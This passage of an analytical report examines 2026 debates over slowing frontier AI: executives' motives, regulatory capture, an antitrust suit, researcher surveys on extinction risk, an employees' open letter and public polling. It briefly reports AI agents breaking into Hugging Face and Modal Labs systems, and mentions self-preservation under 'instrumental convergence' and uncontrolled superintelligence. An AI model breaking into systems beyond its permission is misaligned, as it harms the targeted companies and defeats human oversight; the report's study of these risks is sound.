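Amodei was also working on AI safety in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so it is unlikely that he invented his concerns to sell Claude. But he has to reconcile them with what Anthropic tells investors, such as Tom Brown's forecast that Claude will eventually find compute multipliers on its own. In the November essay, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". The two statements are compatible if people decide how to use Claude's discoveries, but Anthropic still wants to automate most of a process that Amodei considers too dangerous to automate fully.

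Critics who see the calls for a slowdown as marketing point to their timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when the September essay came out, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Quartz had read the January essay partly as a positioning statement. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power to buyers, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled could both alarm regulators and please investors.

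Marketing is a better explanation for why company leaders publicize their warnings than for what they propose. A company that only wanted attention could have warned about AI in general, without asking for government power to block its own models. The timing also fits marketing poorly, since Amodei's November essay came after Anthropic had raised its money, and the founders couldn't sell most of their shares for a year. But Amodei openly says that a reputation for safety attracts researchers and customers, so Anthropic can benefit from its warnings even if they are sincere.

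A more serious worry is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei does not consider how to control the officials who would have the power to stop development.

Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than national law in most areas, and he says that obeying AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably prefer one weak national law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Anthropic has also supported state safety laws that exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which protects small competitors.

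The waiting period could even help Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic's own version applies only to a model that advances the frontier. If a law worked the same way, the leader would have to wait while a company just behind it continued at full speed, narrowing the gap. A rule that delayed everyone equally would preserve the leaders' positions and suit Anthropic better.

OpenAI's June proposal fits the capture explanation better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had explained how federal law should override state law in much more detail than how to measure models, define thresholds or choose assessors. A law written that way could remove state protections before anything replaced them. OpenAI's November proposals on perplexity and thresholds add some of the missing detail but do not specify who would enforce them.

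The record therefore suggests that Amodei's calls come mainly from sincere concern, though they also have commercial benefits. The evidence on Altman is more mixed, because OpenAI paused its own training but asked for rules that would suit it. There is too little evidence to judge the motives of Musk, who endorsed the idea in three words and expected research to continue. Karpf argues that even a sincere leader shouldn't decide how fast the industry moves, and Amodei partly agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

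### The antitrust dispute

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers, but generally allows each to make the same decision independently.

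The subscribers plausibly argue that a slowdown could hurt them. Companies compete partly by improving their models, so if they all agreed to do this more slowly, customers would pay the same for less. The companies might also profit. If every company trained less, Anthropic could use some of its research chips to serve customers it now turns away, without falling behind a rival. OpenAI was also short of compute in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity.

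Evidence of an agreement is much harder to find. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Google released its four Gemini models in the following two months. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, but gave safety reasons specific to that model. Critics cite the continuing releases as a sign that the leaders weren't serious about slowing down, but they also make it less likely that the companies had agreed to do so.

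The leaders disagree about how much the law limits their ability to coordinate. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin giving the public more confidence. Each may be right about a different kind of cooperation. Companies can publish test methods or let evaluators in without promising each other anything, but a joint promise not to train models above a certain size would look much more like an agreement to restrict competition.

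A law requiring every company to wait would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

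## Does commercial success change what AI experts believe about risk?

An engineer at Anthropic may own shares worth millions of dollars and also know the company's models better than any outsider. If that engineer thinks AI is unlikely to cause a disaster, the reason could be knowledge, money or something else. The best way to find out whether money matters would be to ask several hundred scientists how likely they think an AI disaster is, then ask the same people again after some of them have joined companies that pay in shares. A cheaper method would be to compare people in industry with people in universities who have the same training, speciality and seniority.

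Both methods can mislead, because people choose employers that suit their views. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. If 10% of the worried ones and 20% of the others take jobs at AI companies, a third of the companies' new staff will be worried, compared with 53% of the remaining researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind. Selection can also work the other way. Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts researchers, so many of its staff were probably more worried than average before they owned any shares.

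Company researchers also know more about the models because they use them months before the public does. This may make them calmer if they have seen safeguards work, or more frightened if they have seen them fail. AI also became far more capable while revenue grew. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2023 had more money at stake by 2026, but had also seen the company's models break into another company's systems.

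Comparing colleagues with different financial stakes would avoid much of this problem. Anthropic's valuation rose so fast that two engineers who joined a year apart could do the same job and see the same models, yet have very different amounts of money at stake. But the main surveys of AI researchers don't break down answers by how many shares respondents own.

### What the surveys asked

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers to estimate the probability of various outcomes, including some as bad as human extinction (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). A 2024 University College London (UCL) survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In a much smaller survey, Field (2025) asked people how far they agreed with nine statements about AI safety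 (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

| Survey | Respondents | Dates | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | October 2023 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | June to July 2024 | 7.6% |
| Field | 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students | Published in 2025 | About 10% |

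The UCL response rate counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 usable answers came from only 4.3% of the people invited. With so few replies, people who care strongly about AI risk could distort the results, although in the 2023 survey only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

The two large surveys seem to disagree about extinction. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 38% gave at least 10%. In the UCL survey, only 3.4% named existential risk as their biggest worry. Karanam, who sorted most of the UCL answers into categories, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most researchers worry about how people use AI, not about extinction.

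Both results can be true, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and a flood of misinformation is certain might well name misinformation. Another 4% of the UCL respondents named the alignment and control of AI, which many people worry about because failing at it could lead to catastrophe.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. The 2023 survey supports part of this criticism. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, the answer was 17 years away. When they instead named the years and asked for the probabilities, the 50% point was 34 years away. Wording alone can double an estimate, so comparisons between industry and academia are meaningful only within a single survey.

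### Do researchers in industry worry less?

In the 2023 survey, industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about AI than academic researchers, but their median estimates of the danger were the same. Both groups gave a median chance of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 15% for one that was bad on balance. The median for an extremely good outcome was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia, and the median for a good outcome was 30% in industry and 25% in academia.

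Two groups can have the same median and still differ, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. Both medians could be 5% even if one group has many more members who answered 30%. Grace and colleagues also compared samples of people who replied and people who didn't, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who replied. If the industry researchers who didn't reply were mostly well-paid staff with little interest in a $50 reward, the survey would have missed the people with the most money at stake.

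Respondents' estimates varied more with how much they had thought about the issue than with where they worked. On the questions specifically about extinction, the median estimate was 9% among those who had thought about the issue a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. This doesn't show that thinking about the issue makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

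Karanam reports that in the UCL survey, too, the share of researchers most worried about extinction was about the same in industry and academia. But researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, and none named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations. Both answers suit companies that build large data centres and want customers to trust them.

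Other answers don't fit that explanation. About 7% of company researchers were most worried about hype, compared with 4% of the others, though an employee who wanted to protect a high share price would have little reason to complain about hype. About 9% of company researchers were most worried about jobs, compared with 7% of the others. Industry researchers and academics also didn't differ significantly in their support for requiring AI companies to get explicit permission to train models on people's work (43% and 47%), even though such a rule would raise companies' costs.

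Field's survey shows a larger gap on some questions. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
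| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but less likely to call safety work a waste of time. Field's percentages fit a sample of 86 people, only 14 of whom worked in industry, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. The gap of 0.30 on whether the risks are overstated has a standard error of about 0.36, so chance could easily have produced it.

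The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much wider. Most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, so they were probably already worried when they applied. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves) were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

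None of these comparisons isolates the effect of commercial success. "Industry" includes an engineer at a bank as well as one at OpenAI, and the bank's profits don't depend on how fast frontier AI develops. The surveys didn't follow people from one job to another or match them by their earlier views. They provide some evidence against a very large effect of working in industry, but they could easily have missed a moderate effect of owning shares in a frontier AI company.

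Comparisons with people outside the field are no easier to interpret. In the UCL survey, 9% of AI researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. This fits the idea that people favour the technology they work on. But Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which AI experts, whose careers depended on AI, were more worried than superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records. The experts gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%.

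### Before and after ChatGPT

Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers many of the same questions in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the last two surveys. In the table, "human-level AI" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
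| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | not reported | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | not reported | 48% | 38% |
| Wanted society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect human-level AI 13 years sooner, but the average probability they gave to catastrophe fell. The median didn't move, so most of the fall in the average came from fewer people giving high probabilities. Complacency caused by commercial excitement might explain this pattern, but we would also expect it to reduce researchers' interest in safety research, and slightly more of them wanted to prioritise it.

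The fall may not mean that anyone changed their mind. Each survey used a new sample, and in 2022 more than a quarter of respondents dropped out before the end, compared with 5% in 2023. Estimates also vary between surveys for no obvious commercial reason. A separate 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences found a median of 2%.

In any case, 2023 was too early to test the effect of great commercial success. Anthropic earned about 800 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2023. The UCL survey closed in July 2024, before models that reason step by step became common, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Someone would need to repeat one of these surveys with the same questions and, ideally, the same people to learn how the later growth affected opinions.

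Respondents to both large surveys were also divided on the pace of development. In 2023, 35% of researchers said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 27% preferred the current speed and 39% wanted faster progress. In the UCL survey, about 40% disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who consider AGI inevitable worried most about extinction or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't, but that the first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who believe in very powerful AI may be especially keen to work at a frontier company, and they bring their existing fears and enthusiasm with them. High levels of worry among company staff are therefore weak evidence of how the job affected their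 views.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to back an international project to build the technical tools and institutions the world would need to control how fast automated AI research advances. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatures.

The headline of Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstates the letter's request. The signatories wanted the ability to slow progress later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they disagreed about how useful that ability would be. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more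 harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis.

Many signatories stood to lose a lot of money if AI shares fell. They included Anthropic's chief executive and four of its other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and the chief scientist of Meta's AI business. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so most of the less senior signatories probably owned some too.

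Andrew Trask counted the signatures from three companies and divided them by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. The results appear in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

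Anthropic's employees were about five times as likely to sign as Google's. Anthropic's valuation had risen enormously in little over a year, and its business depends almost entirely on frontier AI, while Google's staff own shares in a company that could survive on advertising revenue. If owning valuable AI shares kept people from speaking about danger, we would expect few signatures from Anthropic.

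Anthropic also hires people who worry about AI, and its chief executive signed the letter, so its staff ran little risk by signing. Google did not immediately respond when CNN asked about the letter, and its employees could not be sure what their managers thought. The percentages also include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, who may not have seen the letter before its publication. The 90% of Anthropic's employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or never been asked to sign it.

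Signing also cost very little, so even someone who cared a lot about money could do it. An employee with $5 million of shares might expect pacing to reduce their value by 10%, or $500,000. If the letter made pacing five percentage points more likely, that employee would lose $25,000 on average, but their own signature, one of 1,171, would account for only about $21 of that.

The letter also calls for pacing across the whole frontier, which would cost shareholders much less than a pause by one company. It would be stronger evidence that employees put safety ahead of their shares if they had asked their own companies to slow down first. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, came closest. In a comment accompanying his signature, he wrote that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

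The letter's timing also makes it hard to separate the influence of money from that of new evidence of danger. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter, and its AI agents also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, during that attack. Some signatories gave longer-term reasons. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and has tested AI capabilities for three years, wrote that the recent pace of progress had still been a shock.

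The letter shows that hundreds of people can own shares in AI companies and still publicly warn that AI may advance beyond human control, so money doesn't fully determine what experts believe. But the same people might have asked for more, or asked sooner, if they had owned no shares.

### Experts who oppose slowing down

In 2023, after hundreds of experts and executives called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, two well-known researchers opposed it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, supported regulating products but not research, and compared the pause to "a new wave of obscurantism". Andrew Ng, who founded an AI education company, said a government moratorium would cause significant harm, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*.

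Both had business interests in AI, but LeCun also had a technical reason. He expected future systems to use new designs that would be much easier to control than GPT-4. Three years later, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI business, signed the employees' letter and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks". Two leading scientists at Meta, with a similar interest in its success, took very different positions, but they had also seen very different evidence about what AI could do.

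Company researchers may respond less to money in general than to their employer's competitive position. A shared slowdown could help leading companies and hurt those trying to catch up. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst made a similar argument, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

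Their employers would gain if they won the argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, also worries that a freeze could drive smaller companies out of business or force them to sell to larger ones. The argument also isn't about how dangerous AI is, so someone can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still oppose a slowdown that leaves a few companies in charge of it.

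Dean Ball is one of the few people whose public statements date from both before and after they joined an AI company. As a policy writer, he opposed government limits on who could use new models. He was head of strategic futures at OpenAI when he signed the letter. Ball wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. He could support planning for a slowdown and still oppose those limits, so his case doesn't show that the job changed his mind.

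### What medical research suggests

Medicine has much better evidence on how money affects experts, because researchers can compare hundreds of similar studies with different funders. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and medical device studies in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 studies without industry sponsors reached a favourable conclusion, we would expect about 67 of 100 sponsored studies to reach one.

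The sponsored studies looked no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Sponsors can influence results in subtler ways, such as testing a drug against a weak alternative or not publishing disappointing trials. Companies may also sponsor treatments that are more likely to work, so the ratio doesn't measure bias alone.

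The same concern applies to published AI safety tests. A frontier AI company chooses which dangers to test for, how hard to try to provoke them, and which results to publish. Its researchers could be honest and still make its AI seem safer than it is. This is a good reason to let outsiders design some of the tests.

But the ratio of 1.27 can't be used to correct AI researchers' opinions. Lundh and colleagues compared the results of studies, not private beliefs. Researchers can count how many patients recover in a drug trial, but they have no comparable data on how often advanced AI leads to human extinction. Medicine also has many studies done without industry money, while hardly anyone outside a few AI companies can train a frontier model to check those companies' findings.

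The direction of any bias is also less clear. A drug company almost always gains if a study finds its drug safe and effective. An AI company may gain from reassurance that customers can trust its model, but also from warnings that its technology is powerful or that regulators should restrain less careful rivals. A survey could therefore find no difference between industry and academia even if money had influenced many people, making some more worried and others less.

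### Money on the side of caution

People who warn about AI may have financial interests of their own. A safety researcher whose salary comes from donors who fear a catastrophe would find it awkward to conclude that the danger was small. Two such donors, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded the survey by Grace and colleagues. A fellowship for people who want to reduce the risks of AI funded Field's survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample.

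O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the 2023 survey's focus reflects its organisers' interest in existential risk. The funding may well have influenced which questions the organisers asked, since few other surveys ask for the probability of extinction, but it is less likely to have determined the answers. The organisers kept the invitations vague so that worried researchers wouldn't be more likely than others to reply, offered everyone $50 and registered their analysis in advance. They also published results that wouldn't help a campaign about extinction, including the fall in the average estimate and the finding that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

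The UCL team, which studies the social effects of technology, had its own point of view. It recommends that policymakers concentrate on risks that already worry the public instead of speculating about future ones. Its open question naturally produced a long list of everyday concerns, just as a question about extinction produces estimates of extinction. The two surveys are more informative together than either is alone.

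AI companies and their critics also have financial ties, because some of the money for safety research comes from AI shares. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, announced in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz is the main one behind Open Philanthropy. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, they will give away a further $110 billion or so, valued at the listing price, and some of it may go to AI safety.

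A safety group with such donors has a reason to emphasise the danger of AI, since doing so attracts grants, but also a reason not to demand a slowdown, which would shrink its donors' fortunes. It might also hesitate to criticise Anthropic. An outsider could check by comparing how often groups with and without such donors criticise each company. A difference wouldn't prove that the donations influenced the groups, because those that already admire Anthropic may be more likely to receive money from its investors.

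Donors who own shares in AI companies can still publicly support slowing AI development. Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

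## How does public concern affect fast-growing AI companies?

More Americans worry about AI than five years ago, and far more Americans use it. Public concern has not visibly reduced any frontier AI company's sales so far, even after a senior Anthropic researcher said publicly in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Opposition to data centres could hurt AI companies more, because they have more trouble getting compute than customers.

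### Concern and use since 2021

According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of US adults said in June 2026 that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. Meanwhile, the share who use ChatGPT more than doubled in three years, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

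In Quinnipiac University's polling, the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The share was 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) tracked weekly use of large language models for Elon University.

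| Answer | Pollster | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
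| Uses ChatGPT | Pew Research Center | 18% (2023) | 44% (February 2026) |
| Uses any chatbot | Pew Research Center | 33% (2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| Used a language model in the past week | Rainie and Anderson | 52% (early 2025) | 65% (May 2026) |

Both pollsters that measured AI use found that it grew rapidly, though their figures differ because they surveyed different groups and asked different questions. Revenue grew much faster, with Anthropic's rising about 800-fold between 2023 and the first nine months of 2026.

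Among Americans aged 30 and over, most of the rise in concern came between 2021 and 2023, before AI companies earned much, so rapid revenue growth can't explain that part. It could have contributed to the later rise among people under 30 and to the rise that Quinnipiac found.

A large majority thinks AI is developing too fast, but these polls can't show whether that majority is growing, because the results depend heavily on the answer options. In February 2026, 63% of Pew Research Center's respondents said AI was advancing too quickly. In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that development was too fast, and in October 64% said the same in an AP-NORC poll, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In Pew's poll, 16% chose "not sure", while almost everyone in the other two polls gave an opinion. Among Pew's respondents who had an opinion,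 75% said too quickly.

### Why people use a product and want its maker restrained

In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

People can give both answers without contradicting themselves. Someone who cancels a $20-a-month ChatGPT plan loses the help it provides but leaves the danger practically unchanged, because the company loses only $240 a year and its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $40 billion a year. A rule that binds every company could reduce the danger while letting people keep the product, just as a speed limit makes roads safer for people who still want to drive. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI developers to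 meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

Some people also have little choice about using AI. Pew Research Center found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work, and an employee can't easily boycott a tool that their employer has bought.

Many people also have bigger worries than extinction. Anthropic commissioned YouGov to survey nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 64% feared job losses, the most common fear in every state (Anthropic (2026)). AI going rogue was the least common fear on the list, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. As in the surveys of AI researchers, many more people agree that a catastrophe is possible when asked about it directly than pick it from a list of worries.

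### Why business customers worry about other things

In February 2026, 6% of US adults used Claude and 44% used ChatGPT, but Anthropic earned more than OpenAI in the second quarter. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated that businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. International Business Times reported that more than 1,900 customers each paid the company at least $1 million in the year to September, including about 250 that paid $10 million or more.

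A customer who pays $10 million a year brings in about as much revenue as 42,000 people with $20-a-month subscriptions. If 250,000 of those subscribers left Anthropic in protest, the company would lose $60 million a year, less than 0.1% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. OpenAI is more exposed because it still gets nearly half of its revenue from consumers. But losing a twentieth of that consumer revenue would have cost it less than $250 million of its $10 billion in third-quarter revenue.

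Businesses judge AI mainly by its costs and savings. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026, the complaint threatening its sales was that companies were paying too much for too little. The consultancy Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman called the cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

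Employers and the public may even want opposite things when it comes to jobs. A tool that does the work of three people saves their employer money but threatens their jobs. If AI became better at office work and this made the public more afraid of job losses, it would probably also increase Anthropic's sales.

Businesses care about failures that would hurt them. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, says investors should treat misbehaving AI as an operational risk, which grows as agents get more access to real systems. He says an accident could make companies slow their adoption of AI or lose trust in a supplier, but he gives no example of a customer who has left.

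### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he said that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

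Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026). X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the number of people who saw it may be far lower. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had already given much the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner whose research helped create modern AI, had put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. Two things had changed by September. AI agents had recently broken into another company's systems, and a safety leader at a frontier company was endorsing a colleague's accusations against the company.

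General attitudes to AI hardly moved. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's had a similar number, a change of up to four points could easily be chance. Quinnipiac's result on harm in daily life was two points lower than in March.

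Fear of extinction might have risen more, but the polls before and after September used different questions. In October 2025, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. In a Politico poll by the research firm Public First, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

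YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The surveys are too far apart to attribute the rise to Coxon and Hubinger, but they show that concern has become more partisan.

Support for a pause also depended on which options a poll offered. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, which 47% chose, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Many people who choose a pause over continuing may therefore prefer something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI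 but not stop it. Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51% across the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

Sales kept growing after Coxon's post. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by 14% in October. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, though only the last three weeks of that quarter came after the post. In September, OpenAI was turning away new subscribers to its $200 plan. A large loss of customers would show in these figures, but a small protest might not, particularly since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 that month.

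Investors' views are harder to measure because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell that autumn, but slower growth and falling technology shares could explain the drop. The warnings were well known by November, when investors placed their orders, but they still asked for far more shares than Anthropic was selling. A clearer test would compare the share prices of listed AI companies such as Alphabet with the rest of the market in the days after 8 September.

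The posts may have had more influence on what company leaders said. The Blaze says they prompted Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown. The timing fits, but Amodei gave other reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's chief scientist had called for slower progress two days before Coxon resigned. The public reaction probably made it easier for leaders to say what some of them already believed.

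### Lawsuits, recruitment, insurance and funding

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that a serious accident involving any company's frontier model could trigger "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business. SpaceX warned that its chatbot Grok might offend users or advertisers, but said little about opposition to AI itself, Gizmodo reports.

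These warnings are weak evidence of damage, since a company that lists a risk is better protected if investors later sue. The Hugging Face attack is a better test. It made international news, yet OpenAI and Anthropic each increased their revenue by nearly half that quarter. The result might be different after an accident that hurt many people.

If the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident, rivals lose some of the business. A careless company then has less reason to prevent accidents than if it bore the whole loss itself, and careful companies have a commercial reason to want safety rules that apply to every company.

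**Lawsuits** have had a clearer effect on products than on revenue. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Its revenue still rose about three and a half times that year. Large damages could change this, and would affect the company's finances before they affected demand. Damages of $1 billion, for instance, would equal a tenth of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Other plaintiffs, including chatbot subscribers, have sued because they object to a slowdown.

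**Recruitment** matters because a small number of skilled people do much of the work on new models. Coxon helped to build Anthropic's models by working on pretraining, but one resignation from a company of more than 5,000 people is little evidence of a wider effect. Public concern could also help Anthropic to hire, since some researchers choose the company for its reputation for safety. Detecting an effect would require figures on how many candidates turned down job offers before and after September, or on how much more the companies had to pay.

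Anthropic's prospectus says that a catastrophic AI accident could cause more damage than any available **insurance** policy would cover, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account in International Business Times. If such an accident would cost $300 billion and had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the average yearly loss would be $300 million, which Anthropic could easily afford as a premium. But the insurer would need to have $300 billion ready, and it couldn't spread the risk across thousands of similar customers, as it does with house fires.

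The gap in insurance cover hasn't stopped Anthropic from growing, and it makes caution less profitable in one respect. An insurer would inspect the company's safety measures and charge more if they were poor. Without that cover, Anthropic can't save on premiums by being careful.

Public concern has not measurably hurt **funding**, since Anthropic's record share sale came after the September warnings. Investors might have paid even more without the backlash, but technology shares also fell, so its effect on the price can't be isolated.

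### Opposition to data centres

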